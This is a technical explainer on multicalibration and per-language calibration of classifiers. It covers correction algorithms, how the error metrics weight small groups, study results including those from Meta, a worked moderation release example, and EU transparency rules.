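A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the idea for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone will repay a loan. (The outcome can also be whether a classifier's answer is right, with its confidence as the prediction.) They worried about lenders that give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated for the community, but the lenders still refuse its most reliable borrowers.

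In their definition, $x_i$ is the prediction for person $i$, $p_i$ is the true probability, and $S_v$ is the set of people in group $S$ whose prediction is $v$. A predictor is $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ if, after setting aside at most a share $\alpha$ of the group,

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in S_v}[\,x_i - p_i\,]\Bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every prediction } v$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. It is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is $\alpha$-calibrated on each of them. With $\alpha = 0.05$, predictions must be within 5 points of the truth on average, at every score in every group, except for up to 5% of each group. The ECE in any group is then at most 10 points: up to 5 from the people who meet the limit and up to 5 from the rest.

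The collection cannot include every possible group, because any imperfect model fails on the group of examples it gets wrong, as *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) points out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that are above a minimum size and that a simple rule, such as a combination of four features, can pick out.

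### How the correction loop works

Their algorithm looks for gaps and corrects them one at a time:

1. Start with a prediction of 50% for everyone, or with an existing model's predictions.
2. Divide the predictions into score ranges, for example ten ranges of 10 points each.
3. For each group and score range, compare the average prediction with the share of positive outcomes. Skip any that contain too few examples.
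4. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, shift all the predictions in that group and score range by the gap, keeping them between 0% and 100%.
5. Repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose a platform receives equal numbers of posts in two dialects, A and B, about politics and sport. The model initially gives every post a 50% chance of being hateful, and the developer asks for calibration within each dialect and each topic, which makes four groups.

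| | A, politics | A, sport | B, politics | B, sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that are hateful | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Starting prediction | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After correcting the dialects | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| After correcting the topics | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

After the dialect corrections, the predictions for political posts are 60% or 40%, both 10 points too low, and those for sport posts are 10 points too high. Correcting for topic then makes all four predictions exactly right, even though the developer never listed the combinations of dialect and topic as groups.

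That doesn't always happen. Suppose 70% of posts are hateful in dialect A on politics and in dialect B on sport, and 30% are hateful in the other two combinations. Each dialect and each topic then averages 50%, so the starting predictions are perfectly calibrated in all four groups and the loop changes nothing. The predictions for every combination are still off by 20 percentage points. A developer who wants calibration for each combination of dialect and topic has to include those combinations in the collection of groups.

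The loop always ends because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, and the mean squared error cannot fall below zero. Shifting a share $q$ of all examples by their average gap $d$ lowers that error by $qd^2$. For example, correcting a 20-point gap in 1% of the data lowers it by 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004. In theory, then, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that the number of labelled examples needed grows at most in proportion to

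$$\frac{\log |\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 1,000 groups to a million only doubles this bound, while halving the smallest group's size multiplies it by 2.8 and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Having many groups is therefore cheap in data, but having small ones is expensive. The loop's running time, however, grows in proportion to the number of groups.

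In practice the loop can overfit, because a group may have only a few examples in a given score range. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem by correcting all of a group's examples above or below a given score together, so each correction uses more examples. The paper applies this method to language models' answers.

### How much should a small group count?

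Measures of multicalibration error usually take a maximum over groups, but they differ greatly in how much weight they give small groups. A group with 1% of the data and a calibration gap of 40 points would count as 40 in the plain worst-group ECE that Hansen and colleagues report. Guy and colleagues use a signal-to-noise weighting that multiplies the gap by roughly the square root of the group's share of the data, which gives 4. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, multiply by the share itself, which gives 0.4.

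The choice can determine which group looks worst. This example assumes that the groups have similar score distributions, and treats all three measures as applying to the same gap:

| Group | Share of data | Gap | Unweighted | Square root of share | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dialect on one topic | 1% | 40 | **40** | 4 | 0.4 |
| One topic | 25% | 12 | 12 | **6** | 3 |
| All examples | 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

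The unweighted maximum is 40, from the small group, and would stay at 40 even if the errors in the other two rows fell to zero. With square-root weighting, the maximum is 6, from the topic, and a 40-point gap in the small group counts no more than a 4-point gap across all users. With weighting by share, the maximum is 4 whether or not the small group has a problem, because a group with 1% of the data can never count for more than 1 point.

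Some papers use more than one weighting. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, the multicalibration error weights groups by size, while MaxECE removes the effect of size. The 40-point gap in the 1% group would count for at most 0.4 points in the first and 40 in the second. Detommaso and colleagues weight the squared gap by group size, which gives 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.0016. The square root of that is 4 points, the same as under square-root weighting.

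A practical argument for weighting by size is that a group too rare to appear in any realistic sample could determine an unweighted maximum, and no audit would find it (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026, *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*).

They also show that a model can have a low worst-group error without being close to multicalibrated. In a version of their example, three equally common kinds of comment are hateful 80%, 20% and 90% of the time. One group contains the first two kinds and another contains the last two. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated in the first group and only 5 points too low in the second. Giving all comments in a group the same prediction would require 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, but the middle kind belongs to both and can't receive two different predictions. The only way to be calibrated in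 both groups is to predict the true rate for each kind, which would change the predictions by 33 points on average.

If the third rate were exactly 80%, the same model would be perfectly multicalibrated and need no change. At a rate even slightly above 80%, the required change jumps to about 30 points. No finite sample can distinguish 80% from a rate just above it, so the required change is impossible to measure in general.

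Derhake and colleagues solve this by treating every intersection of groups as its own group. This splits the data into pieces that do not overlap, and the distance is the average error of the pieces, weighted by size. A piece's error here is the smallest change that would calibrate it, not its ECE. An auditor can estimate the distance if there are few pieces, but 20 overlapping groups can produce about a million. Languages do not normally overlap, so the measure becomes a weighted average over languages.

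### Are calibrated models already multicalibrated?

Hansen and colleagues did the largest comparison of correction methods, with more than 45,000 runs on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, such as married people over 60 in credit data and comments that mention Muslims in a test of toxic language.

They tested the original loop and a newer family of methods by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, which treats multicalibration as a game between two players. They measured worst-group ECE with ten bins, and a smoothed ECE that averages over nearby scores instead of using bins. On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall gained little from correction. The table gives worst-group ECE, then worst-group smoothed ECE, on a US survey of medical spending.

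| Model | No correction | Original loop | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 10.6 / 8.6 | 12.2 / 10.4 | 8.8 / 7.6 | 10.8 / 8.9 |
| Random forest | 9.4 / 8.3 | 12.2 / 10.4 | 10.6 / 10.1 | 8.9 / 8.4 |
| Logistic regression | 10.6 / 8.3 | 12.2 / 10.4 | 11.4 / 9.0 | 10.9 / 9.7 |
| Decision tree | 26.1 / 16.6 | 12.2 / 10.4 | 15.6 / 15.5 | 19.6 / 18.6 |
| Support vector machine | 37.6 / 18.6 | 12.2 / 10.4 | 15.6 / 15.5 | 23.1 / 21.8 |
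| Naive Bayes | 54.4 / 28.7 | 12.2 / 10.4 | 15.6 / 15.5 | 12.8 / 12.2 |

Before correction, the first three models had an overall ECE of about 2 points, and the other three had 7 to 28. All the methods improved naive Bayes a lot, but they changed the first three models only slightly, and often for the worse.

For decision trees, the choice of metric affects which method looks best. The game-based method cuts worst-group ECE from 26.1 to 15.6 but smoothed ECE only from 16.6 to 15.5, and the second drop is within the variation between runs. Isotonic regression lowers worst-group ECE but raises smoothed ECE. The two metrics disagreed less in larger groups, and on datasets with more than 100,000 examples they almost always favoured the same method.

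The original loop has the same result in every row, probably because Hansen and colleagues let the share of training data reserved for correction go up to 100%. If the best setting reserved all the data, there was no trained model to correct, and the loop built its own predictor from the groups. That predictor was 83.5% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network.

"Nearly multicalibrated" here means only that the available methods could not reliably lower the neural network's worst-group ECE, which was still almost five times its overall ECE. Much of that error may be noise. The survey has about 11,000 people, so a group at the study's minimum size of 0.5% would have about 55 members before the data were split for training and testing.

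Correction helped more on text and images, where the original loop lowered the worst-group smoothed ECE in five of six experiments. The biggest drop, on tissue images, was from 7 points to 2. For a toxic-comment classifier, the loop lowered the error from 6.0 to 4.3, but isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, lowered it to 3.2. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such simple methods first.

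*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* broadly agrees, although it weights groups by size. Across 240 runs on tabular data, correcting models trained on ordinary labels did not always lower their multicalibration error, partly because many had little error to begin with. Jin and colleagues disagree, because ordinary training often did not produce multicalibrated models in their experiments, which used about 50 groups for each census task.

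When Guy and colleagues ran their tablet-computer prediction on Orange County alone, with about 10,700 households, isotonic regression lowered the overall calibration error from 4.1 points to 1.4, about what chance alone would produce. But among up to 1,000 automatically generated groups, the strongest evidence of miscalibration was still 4.5 times the noise level, down from 7.2. The worst group was now a narrow one, defined partly by the language the household spoke. The worst of 1,000 independent groups would reach a little under 4 by chance, so some miscalibration probably remains, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

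### Meta's results

Researchers at Meta report much larger gains. Their method, described in *MCGrad*, does not need a list of groups, only the features that might define them. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct some of the error left by the earlier ones:

1. Give the trees the chosen features and the model's current prediction.
2. Fit them to the outcomes. One branch might contain people under 25 in one region with a score above 70%, which is a group and a score range, as in the original loop.
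3. Add the trees' corrections to the model's raw scores, then multiply the scores by a single fitted number.
4. Repeat with the new predictions, since correcting one group may have disturbed another.
5. Stop when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. If the first round doesn't help, leave the model unchanged.

Jin and colleagues use similar trees, but with named groups and only one round of fitting. They prove that one round is enough if a second would barely reduce the squared error, a condition that held on their datasets. For example, if a second round would lower the squared error by 0.0001, the multicalibration error is at most 1 point (the square root of 0.0001) plus an allowance for rounding. But stopping Meta's method after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of 11 datasets.

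Those 11 datasets cover tasks such as predicting income, mortgage approval and loan default. The table shows the average reduction in multicalibration error, with square-root weighting, compared with an uncorrected logistic regression.

| Method | Many automatically generated groups | Fewer than 15 named groups |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's method | 56.1% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 11.9% | 51% |
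| Original loop | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

Meta's method performs much better than the others on groups that nobody named in advance. On the named groups, it performs only slightly better than Jin and colleagues' method and has the lowest error on five of the 11 datasets, even without the list of named groups that the other two multicalibration methods received. With 1,000 groups, it added about 20 microseconds to each prediction, while the original loop added about 5,000.

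*MCGrad* also reports online tests on 27 models in use at Meta. On 24 of them, the new method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which fits two numbers to turn raw scores into probabilities. The tests used each model's own performance metric, not multicalibration error, so they don't show that the worst group improved. The paper doesn't break down its production results by language.

Part of the gain probably comes from better predictions in general. On the same 24 models, the method also improved how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones. Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking unchanged, so the trees must have captured useful information in the features that the original model did not.

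On another Meta platform, the method lowered overall ECE for 86% of 120 models, with a median cut of 54%. The baseline was uncalibrated models, so a simpler correction might have achieved some of the same improvement. For the worst tenth of the models, ECE rose by at least 7.6%. Meta's researchers examined a sample of models with poor results and traced most of the problems to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

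### Why do the findings differ?

*MCGrad* reports that its results contradict Hansen and colleagues' observations that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are separated by dataset. Meta's method lowered multicalibration error by only 2.8% on the medical survey and 4% on the credit data, both of which Hansen and colleagues also used. The largest reduction, 93%, was on a census task with 3.2 million people, while Hansen and colleagues' largest tabular dataset had about 200,000.

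Larger datasets give a method more to learn from, and they also raise the error score for a given gap. Meta's multicalibration error divides each gap by its expected noise, so the same gap in percentage points scores 17 times as high on the census task as on the medical survey. The uncorrected model scored 3.9 on the survey, close to what chance could produce across many groups, so there was little error for a method to remove.

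The studies also differ in their groups and methods. Hansen and colleagues checked a few named groups without weighting them, and their correction methods were very sensitive to settings. Meta's main result covers a huge number of generated groups, and Meta's method limits overfitting and stops early. Hansen and colleagues saw accuracy fall mainly when they reserved a lot of training data for correction. For neural networks on mortgage data, reserving 40% gave the lowest worst-group error but lowered accuracy by about 2 points compared with reserving 10%.

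Neither study shows what would happen with a multilingual text classifier. Meta's researchers have not tested their method on text or images, and they warn that it could make predictions worse if the population changes after fitting. Both studies cover only yes-or-no tasks. According to Hansen and colleagues, the data needed to extend multicalibration to every answer a classifier can give usually grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. A developer can avoid this by correcting only the confidence in the chosen answer, which is either right or wrong. Detommaso and colleagues do this for language models.

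### Choosing the groups

Meta's researchers found that many engineers struggled to say which groups their models should protect. Naming features is easier, but it still misses any group defined by an unrecorded feature. If a platform does not record dialect, for example, its developers cannot directly check whether the classifier is calibrated for each dialect.

Evaluators can also generate groups automatically. Guy and colleagues start with the whole dataset, choose a feature at random, split the data at that feature's median and continue with one half, chosen at random. They repeat this until the group is close to a minimum size, such as ten members, and save every group formed along the way. This can find problems that nobody thought to look for, but it also produces many tiny groups.

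Text often comes without recorded features to define groups by. Detommaso and colleagues form groups by clustering similar questions, or by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each one. Hansen and colleagues group Amazon reviews by whether they contain particular words, such as "book" or "food". A word list for a multilingual classifier would have to cover every language, or the groups would consist mostly of English text.

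The minimum group size matters as much as the features that define the groups. Hansen and colleagues set it at 0.5% of the data because correction methods overfit smaller groups and might do no better than ordinary calibration if all the groups are large. If the 1,000 combinations of language, topic and age band were equally common, each would hold 0.1% of the data, too little to qualify. The 100 combinations of language and age band would each hold 1%, so a developer could check those, but within them, errors on one topic could still cancel out against opposite errors on others.

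## What should be measured and decided before a multilingual classifier is released?

Before release, a developer should test the classifier on real examples in every language it will serve, and decide separately for each language what the software may do on its own. A single confidence threshold for all languages can perform well overall and still perform poorly in some of them.

### What happens when software acts on confidence

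Confidence scores can be used to save money. A small model answers every question, and the ones with the lowest confidence scores go to a larger, more expensive model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. In each of three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), it paired a model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with one of 3 to 4 billion. The tasks were reading comprehension (Belebele), sorting short texts by topic (SIB-200), and exam-style knowledge and reasoning questions (MMLU-ProX-Lite).

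Confidence was the small model's probability for its first choice minus its probability for its second. One version of the system ranked the questions from all four languages together and forwarded the half with the lowest confidence. The other ranked each language separately and forwarded the lowest-confidence half of each.

The joint ranking treated languages most unequally with Qwen3 on Belebele:

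| Language | Small model's accuracy (%) | Large model's accuracy (%) | Questions passed on (%) | Accuracy of the combined system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2 | 88.3 | 28.3 | 81.6 |
| Bangla | 38.8 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 58.1 |
| Hindi | 43.0 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| Urdu | 40.7 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 61.2 |

Hindi speakers got the larger model about twice as often as English speakers, a difference of 30.3 points. Across the nine combinations of task and model family, the difference between the languages that got the larger model most and least often ranged from 3.4 to 30.3 points. English speakers got it least often on average, 44% of the time. This is not obviously unfair, because the small models usually made more mistakes in the other languages.

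Equal quotas removed the difference and changed overall accuracy by at most 0.7 points. They did not make the languages equally accurate, because the models' starting accuracy differs by language and the larger model helps some languages more than others. In the table, sending every question to the larger model would still leave English at 88% and Bangla at 69%. The larger model adds 30 points in Bangla but only 16 in English, so giving English a bigger share of its time can lower accuracy in Bangla by more than it raises accuracy in English. Equal quotas lowered accuracy in the worst language in five of the nine combinations, left it unchanged in three and raised it slightly in one. With Qwen3 on Belebele, it fell from 58.1% to 56.3%.

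On MMLU-ProX-Lite, choosing questions by confidence was hardly better than choosing them at random, with a gain of 1.1 points for Llama 3.2 and no reliable gain for the other two model families. Even on the 20% of questions where the small models were most confident, they were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. The larger models could have corrected many errors, since a perfect choice of questions would have raised accuracy to between 33% and 36%, rather than the actual 20% to 25%. Neither a joint ranking nor equal quotas can help much if confidence does not predict errors.

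Calibration directly affects what software does when it compares confidence with a price. Paganelli and colleagues used their success predictors to choose among eight model configurations for maths problems in ten languages. Always using the strongest configuration solved 85.9% of the problems.

| Training of the success predictor | Problems solved (%) | Cost saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 80.8 | 33.7 |
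| English only, then recalibrated on all ten languages | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| All ten languages, same number of examples | 86.6 | 13.0 |

The English-trained predictor saved the most money but solved the fewest problems. Recalibration recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap with multilingual training when success and cost were scored together. Multilingual training also made the predictor better at distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which recalibration cannot do.

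In moderation, a person usually decides when the classifier does not. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained inexpensive classifiers on news and tweets in African languages. People would handle any input the classifier was unsure about, and the goal was for at most 10% of all inputs to receive a wrong automatic label. A threshold fitted on all languages together sent only 9.5% of Somali news articles to people, and 79.5% of the automatic Somali labels were right. A separate threshold for Somali raised that accuracy to 94.4%, but people had to read 42.9% of the articles.

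The 10% limit on wrong automatic labels, measured as a share of all inputs, can be met even when most automatic labels are wrong. In Oromo, a language absent from the training data, the software labelled 9.3% of tweets itself under the shared threshold. Only 33.8% of those labels were right, no better than guessing among three sentiments, yet the wrong ones made up only 0.093 × 66.2% ≈ 6% of all Oromo tweets. A developer should therefore also limit the share of automatic labels that are wrong.

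Confidence can also become less useful without a rise in calibration error. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial classifier called Jev on sentiment and emotion in Indonesian regional languages such as Javanese and Buginese. Its ECE was no higher there than in Indonesian, although they had predicted it would be. But its confidence separated right from wrong answers less well on all three datasets, so a confidence threshold would filter out fewer of the mistakes.

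### How well calibrated are moderation and safety classifiers?

Many chatbots rely on guard models, which are language models that check users' requests and the chatbot's replies for harmful content. These models have been poorly calibrated on English-language safety tests, and few measurements by language have been published. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. Most were overconfident, and even the best had an average ECE above 10 points.

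| Guard model | What it checked | Average ECE | Highest ECE on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Requests | 14.4 | 33.8 |
| Llama-Guard3 | Requests | 16.1 | 33.4 |
| Llama-Guard | Requests | 28.5 | 68.1 |
| MD-Judge | Replies | 11.4 | 17.7 |

These averages and maxima are across benchmarks, not languages. In another test, using requests written to get past safeguards, WildGuard detected harmful requests well (F1 of 92.8) but had an ECE of 34.9.

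Du and colleagues come closest to measuring calibration by language. They tested 25 decision models on safety tasks, among other tasks. In languages other than English, accuracy on the safety tasks fell by an average of 4.3 points, while confidence fell by only 1.3. In Swahili, overconfidence was 11.6 points higher than in English, the largest increase for any combination of language and task type.

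The Swahili figure should be treated with some caution because each benchmark had at most 100 examples per language, and much of the fall in accuracy came from a toxicity test on which the models scored only 57% in English. Safety accuracy fell by 15 points in Swahili and 5 in Tamil, but these results are not fully comparable because human translators produced the Swahili toxicity examples and a language model produced the Tamil ones.

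Developers of multilingual guard models also publish error rates by language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports separate rates for harmless content that the guard blocks and harmful content that it misses. Its training data is designed to keep the guard from treating a non-Latin script as a sign of danger. Both rates are useful, but they describe decisions at a particular threshold and do not show whether 95% confidence means the same thing in Hindi as in English.

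### A release procedure

A developer can cover most of these problems in six steps:

1. List the languages expected in use, with each one's likely share of the traffic. Include dialects and mixtures of languages that are common among the users.
2. Decide what level of error is acceptable for each automatic action, before seeing any results.
3. Collect examples from real traffic in each language and have fluent speakers label them. Keep the examples for fitting repairs separate from those for testing.
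4. For each language, record the number of test examples, accuracy, average confidence, ECE with an interval, and the share of automatic decisions that are right. Comparing average confidence with accuracy gives the overall direction of the error.
5. Report the average and the maximum ECE together, state the weights behind the average, and name the worst language.
6. Decide for each language whether to release the classifier as it is, recalibrate it, give it a separate threshold, leave decisions to people, or withhold it.

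The third step is the most expensive. Translating an English test set with a language model is cheaper, but it can hide lost accuracy as well as overconfidence. On Belebele in Tamil, Du and colleagues' models answered 83.5% of questions correctly in the human translation and 92.6% in the machine translation, compared with 98.8% in English. A developer with only the machine translation would have missed more than half of the loss in accuracy. Machine translations were easier in all 23 comparisons, though only 12 of the differences were statistically significant.

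Genuine text can also give misleading results if it comes from the wrong source. When Vangala and Vangala fitted thresholds on one official part of a tweet collection and tested them on another, the classifier's set of plausible labels included the correct one for only 79.8% of Moroccan Arabic tweets, instead of the intended 90%. When they mixed the two parts and split them at random, the figure rose to 90%.

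### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to use a classifier on comments that users have reported as hateful. In every language, about half of the reported comments are hateful. The company will automatically delete a comment if the classifier gives at least 95% confidence that it is hateful. Moderators will read the rest, using the classifier's confidence to help decide what to read first.

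The company sets two requirements for each language. The upper end of the interval for ECE must be no higher than 6 points, and at least 90% of automatic deletions must be right, even at the lower end of that interval. These are the invented test results, with rough intervals wide enough to hold for all five languages at once:

| Language | Share of reports | Test comments | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE (interval) | Deletions that are right |
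|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 2,000 | 90% | 93% | 3 (1–5) | 95% |
| Portuguese | 20% | 2,000 | 88% | 96% | 8 (6–10) | 88% |
| Turkish | 12% | 2,000 | 87% | 91% | 4 (2–6) | 86% |
| Tamil | 6% | 2,000 | 72% | 86% | 14 (11–17) | 75% |
| Amharic | 2% | 400 | 52% | 83% | 31 (25–37) | 54% |

The average ECE is 5.3 points if each language counts by its share of reports and 12 if all count equally. Amharic has the highest ECE, at 31 points. The model is overconfident in all five languages.

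English meets both requirements, so the company releases the classifier there unchanged.

Portuguese fails both, but its accuracy is close to that of English. The company fits a temperature on 500 separate Portuguese comments, which lowers the ECE to 3. Fewer comments now reach 95% confidence, and 94% of the deletions are right. Because this classifier has only two answers, a higher threshold could have had the same effect on deletions, but it would not have corrected the confidence moderators see on the remaining comments.

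In Turkish, the classifier meets the requirement for ECE but not the one for deletions. Its errors are concentrated among its most confident predictions, and ECE averages these with all the others. The company raises the Turkish threshold to 99%, and 95% of deletions are then correct.

Recalibration also lowers the Tamil ECE to 3, but then only 20 of the 2,000 test comments reach 95% confidence. Nineteen of those 20 are hateful, but with so few examples the true share could plausibly be 75%. The company leaves all Tamil deletions to moderators and uses the recalibrated confidence only to order their queue.

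In Amharic, the classifier does no better than guessing. A high enough temperature would bring its ECE close to zero by giving nearly every comment a confidence of about 50%, but those scores would be useless. The company withholds the classifier for Amharic, and moderators read the comments without a score. If the company has no moderators who read Amharic, it has to hire some before it can moderate the language properly.

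| Language | Decision | Comments deleted automatically, before | After | Deletions that are right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Release | 35% | 35% | 95% |
| Portuguese | Recalibrate | 40% | 30% | 94% |
| Turkish | Set its own threshold | 25% | 15% | 95% |
| Tamil | Human review | 20% | 0% | – |
| Amharic | Withhold | 20% | 0% | – |

For every 100,000 reported comments, these decisions reduce wrongful deletions from about 2,900 to 1,500, but moderators have to read 4,800 more comments, an increase of about 7%. Withholding the classifier in Amharic prevents only 184 of the wrongful deletions, while the changes in Portuguese and Turkish prevent 930. Fixing only the worst language would therefore have left most of the avoidable deletions in place. A company that looked only at the average might still have released the classifier in Amharic.

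The company should publish the Amharic result even though it withheld the classifier there. Otherwise its worst-language ECE would appear to be 4.

Low-confidence decisions can also go to another classifier instead of a person. When Fadli and colleagues sent the 10% to 30% of decisions on which Jev was least confident to a classifier trained on local data, the combination did at least as well as the better of the two alone. Replacing the original sentence with a human translation into Indonesian raised Jev's accuracy by up to 37 points. A developer could therefore try translating text from a language the classifier handles poorly into a related one it handles better, though machine translation may not help as much.

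### Untested languages and mixed text

A model usually accepts many more languages than anyone has tested, and the Oromo result shows why confidence is not a sufficient safeguard in untested languages. The safest default is to allow automatic decisions only in languages on an approved list and send everything else to human reviewers.

This requires software that detects the language of each comment. Such software is less reliable for rare languages, and it can also wrongly assign comments in common languages to them. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 comments are in a rare language, and the detector finds all of them but also assigns 0.5% of the others to it. About a fifth of the comments in the rare-language group, 490 of 2,490, are then in the wrong language. The developer should calculate ECE and error rates by detected language as well as by true language, because the detected language determines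 which temperature and threshold the classifier uses.

Text that mixes languages or uses an unusual script is hard to place in a list of languages. For example, a Tamil speaker may write Tamil words in Latin letters and add English phrases. Test results for Tamil and English may not apply to such a comment, and calibration studies rarely test this kind of writing. If it is common on a platform, the developer should treat it as a separate group with its own test examples. Until those exist, moderators should make the decisions about these comments.

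### Testing again after an update

An update can greatly reduce a model's accuracy in one language while changing it little in English. Du and colleagues trained a model on additional English examples of judging whether a passage is relevant to a query. Its accuracy on this task fell from 93.7% to 67.0% in Tamil but stayed within 3 points of its earlier level in English.

Changing the base model can have a similar effect. Two of the decision models that Du and colleagues tested came from the same developer but used different base models. One was 3 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, and the other was 15 points less accurate. The developer should therefore repeat the tests in every language after changing the model, its training data, the prompt or the language detector. Old temperatures and thresholds may not fit the new model. If an outside company supplies the model, the developer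 needs to know which version is running and when it changes.

Traffic changes too, even if the software does not. Having people label a small random sample of comments from each language every month can reveal a large deterioration. The sample should include both comments that the software left up and comments it deleted. Appeals are a poor substitute because many users never appeal, and nobody appeals against a hateful comment that stays up unnoticed.

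### What does EU law require?

Neither the EU's Digital Services Act nor its AI Act requires developers to publish calibration error. The Digital Services Act comes closer than the AI Act to requiring results by language. According to the European Commission, all providers of intermediary services have had to report on their moderation at least once a year since 17 February 2024, including the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Very large platforms (at least 45 million users in the EU) must report twice a year.

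Article 42(2)(c) of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report their accuracy indicators separately for each official language of the member states. The Commission's standard templates, which took effect on 1 July 2025, call for accuracy, precision and recall in all 24 languages. The first reports to follow these templates were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined these reports.

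Compliance was uneven across the eight large social media platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which is a poor substitute because a country can have several official languages, as Belgium does with three. Trujillo and colleagues say in one passage that LinkedIn gave figures for 22 languages, but elsewhere they say it reported by country.

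Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a classifier when violations are rare. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. These figures would be compatible if, for example, one post in 1,000 broke the rules. Software that found 52% of those posts with a precision of 96% would make about 50 mistakes per 100,000 posts, so its accuracy would be 99.95% even though it missed nearly half the violations. None of the three measures compares the classifier's confidence with its accuracy, so a platform could report all of them correctly without knowing whether its classifier is calibrated in any language.

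The EU AI Act's main accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. Its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation. Under the text adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to state their accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them, when appropriate, to describe performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. Speakers of a particular language could be such a group, but Article 13 does not mention language.

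Under the original text, most of these requirements apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so a provider should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date.
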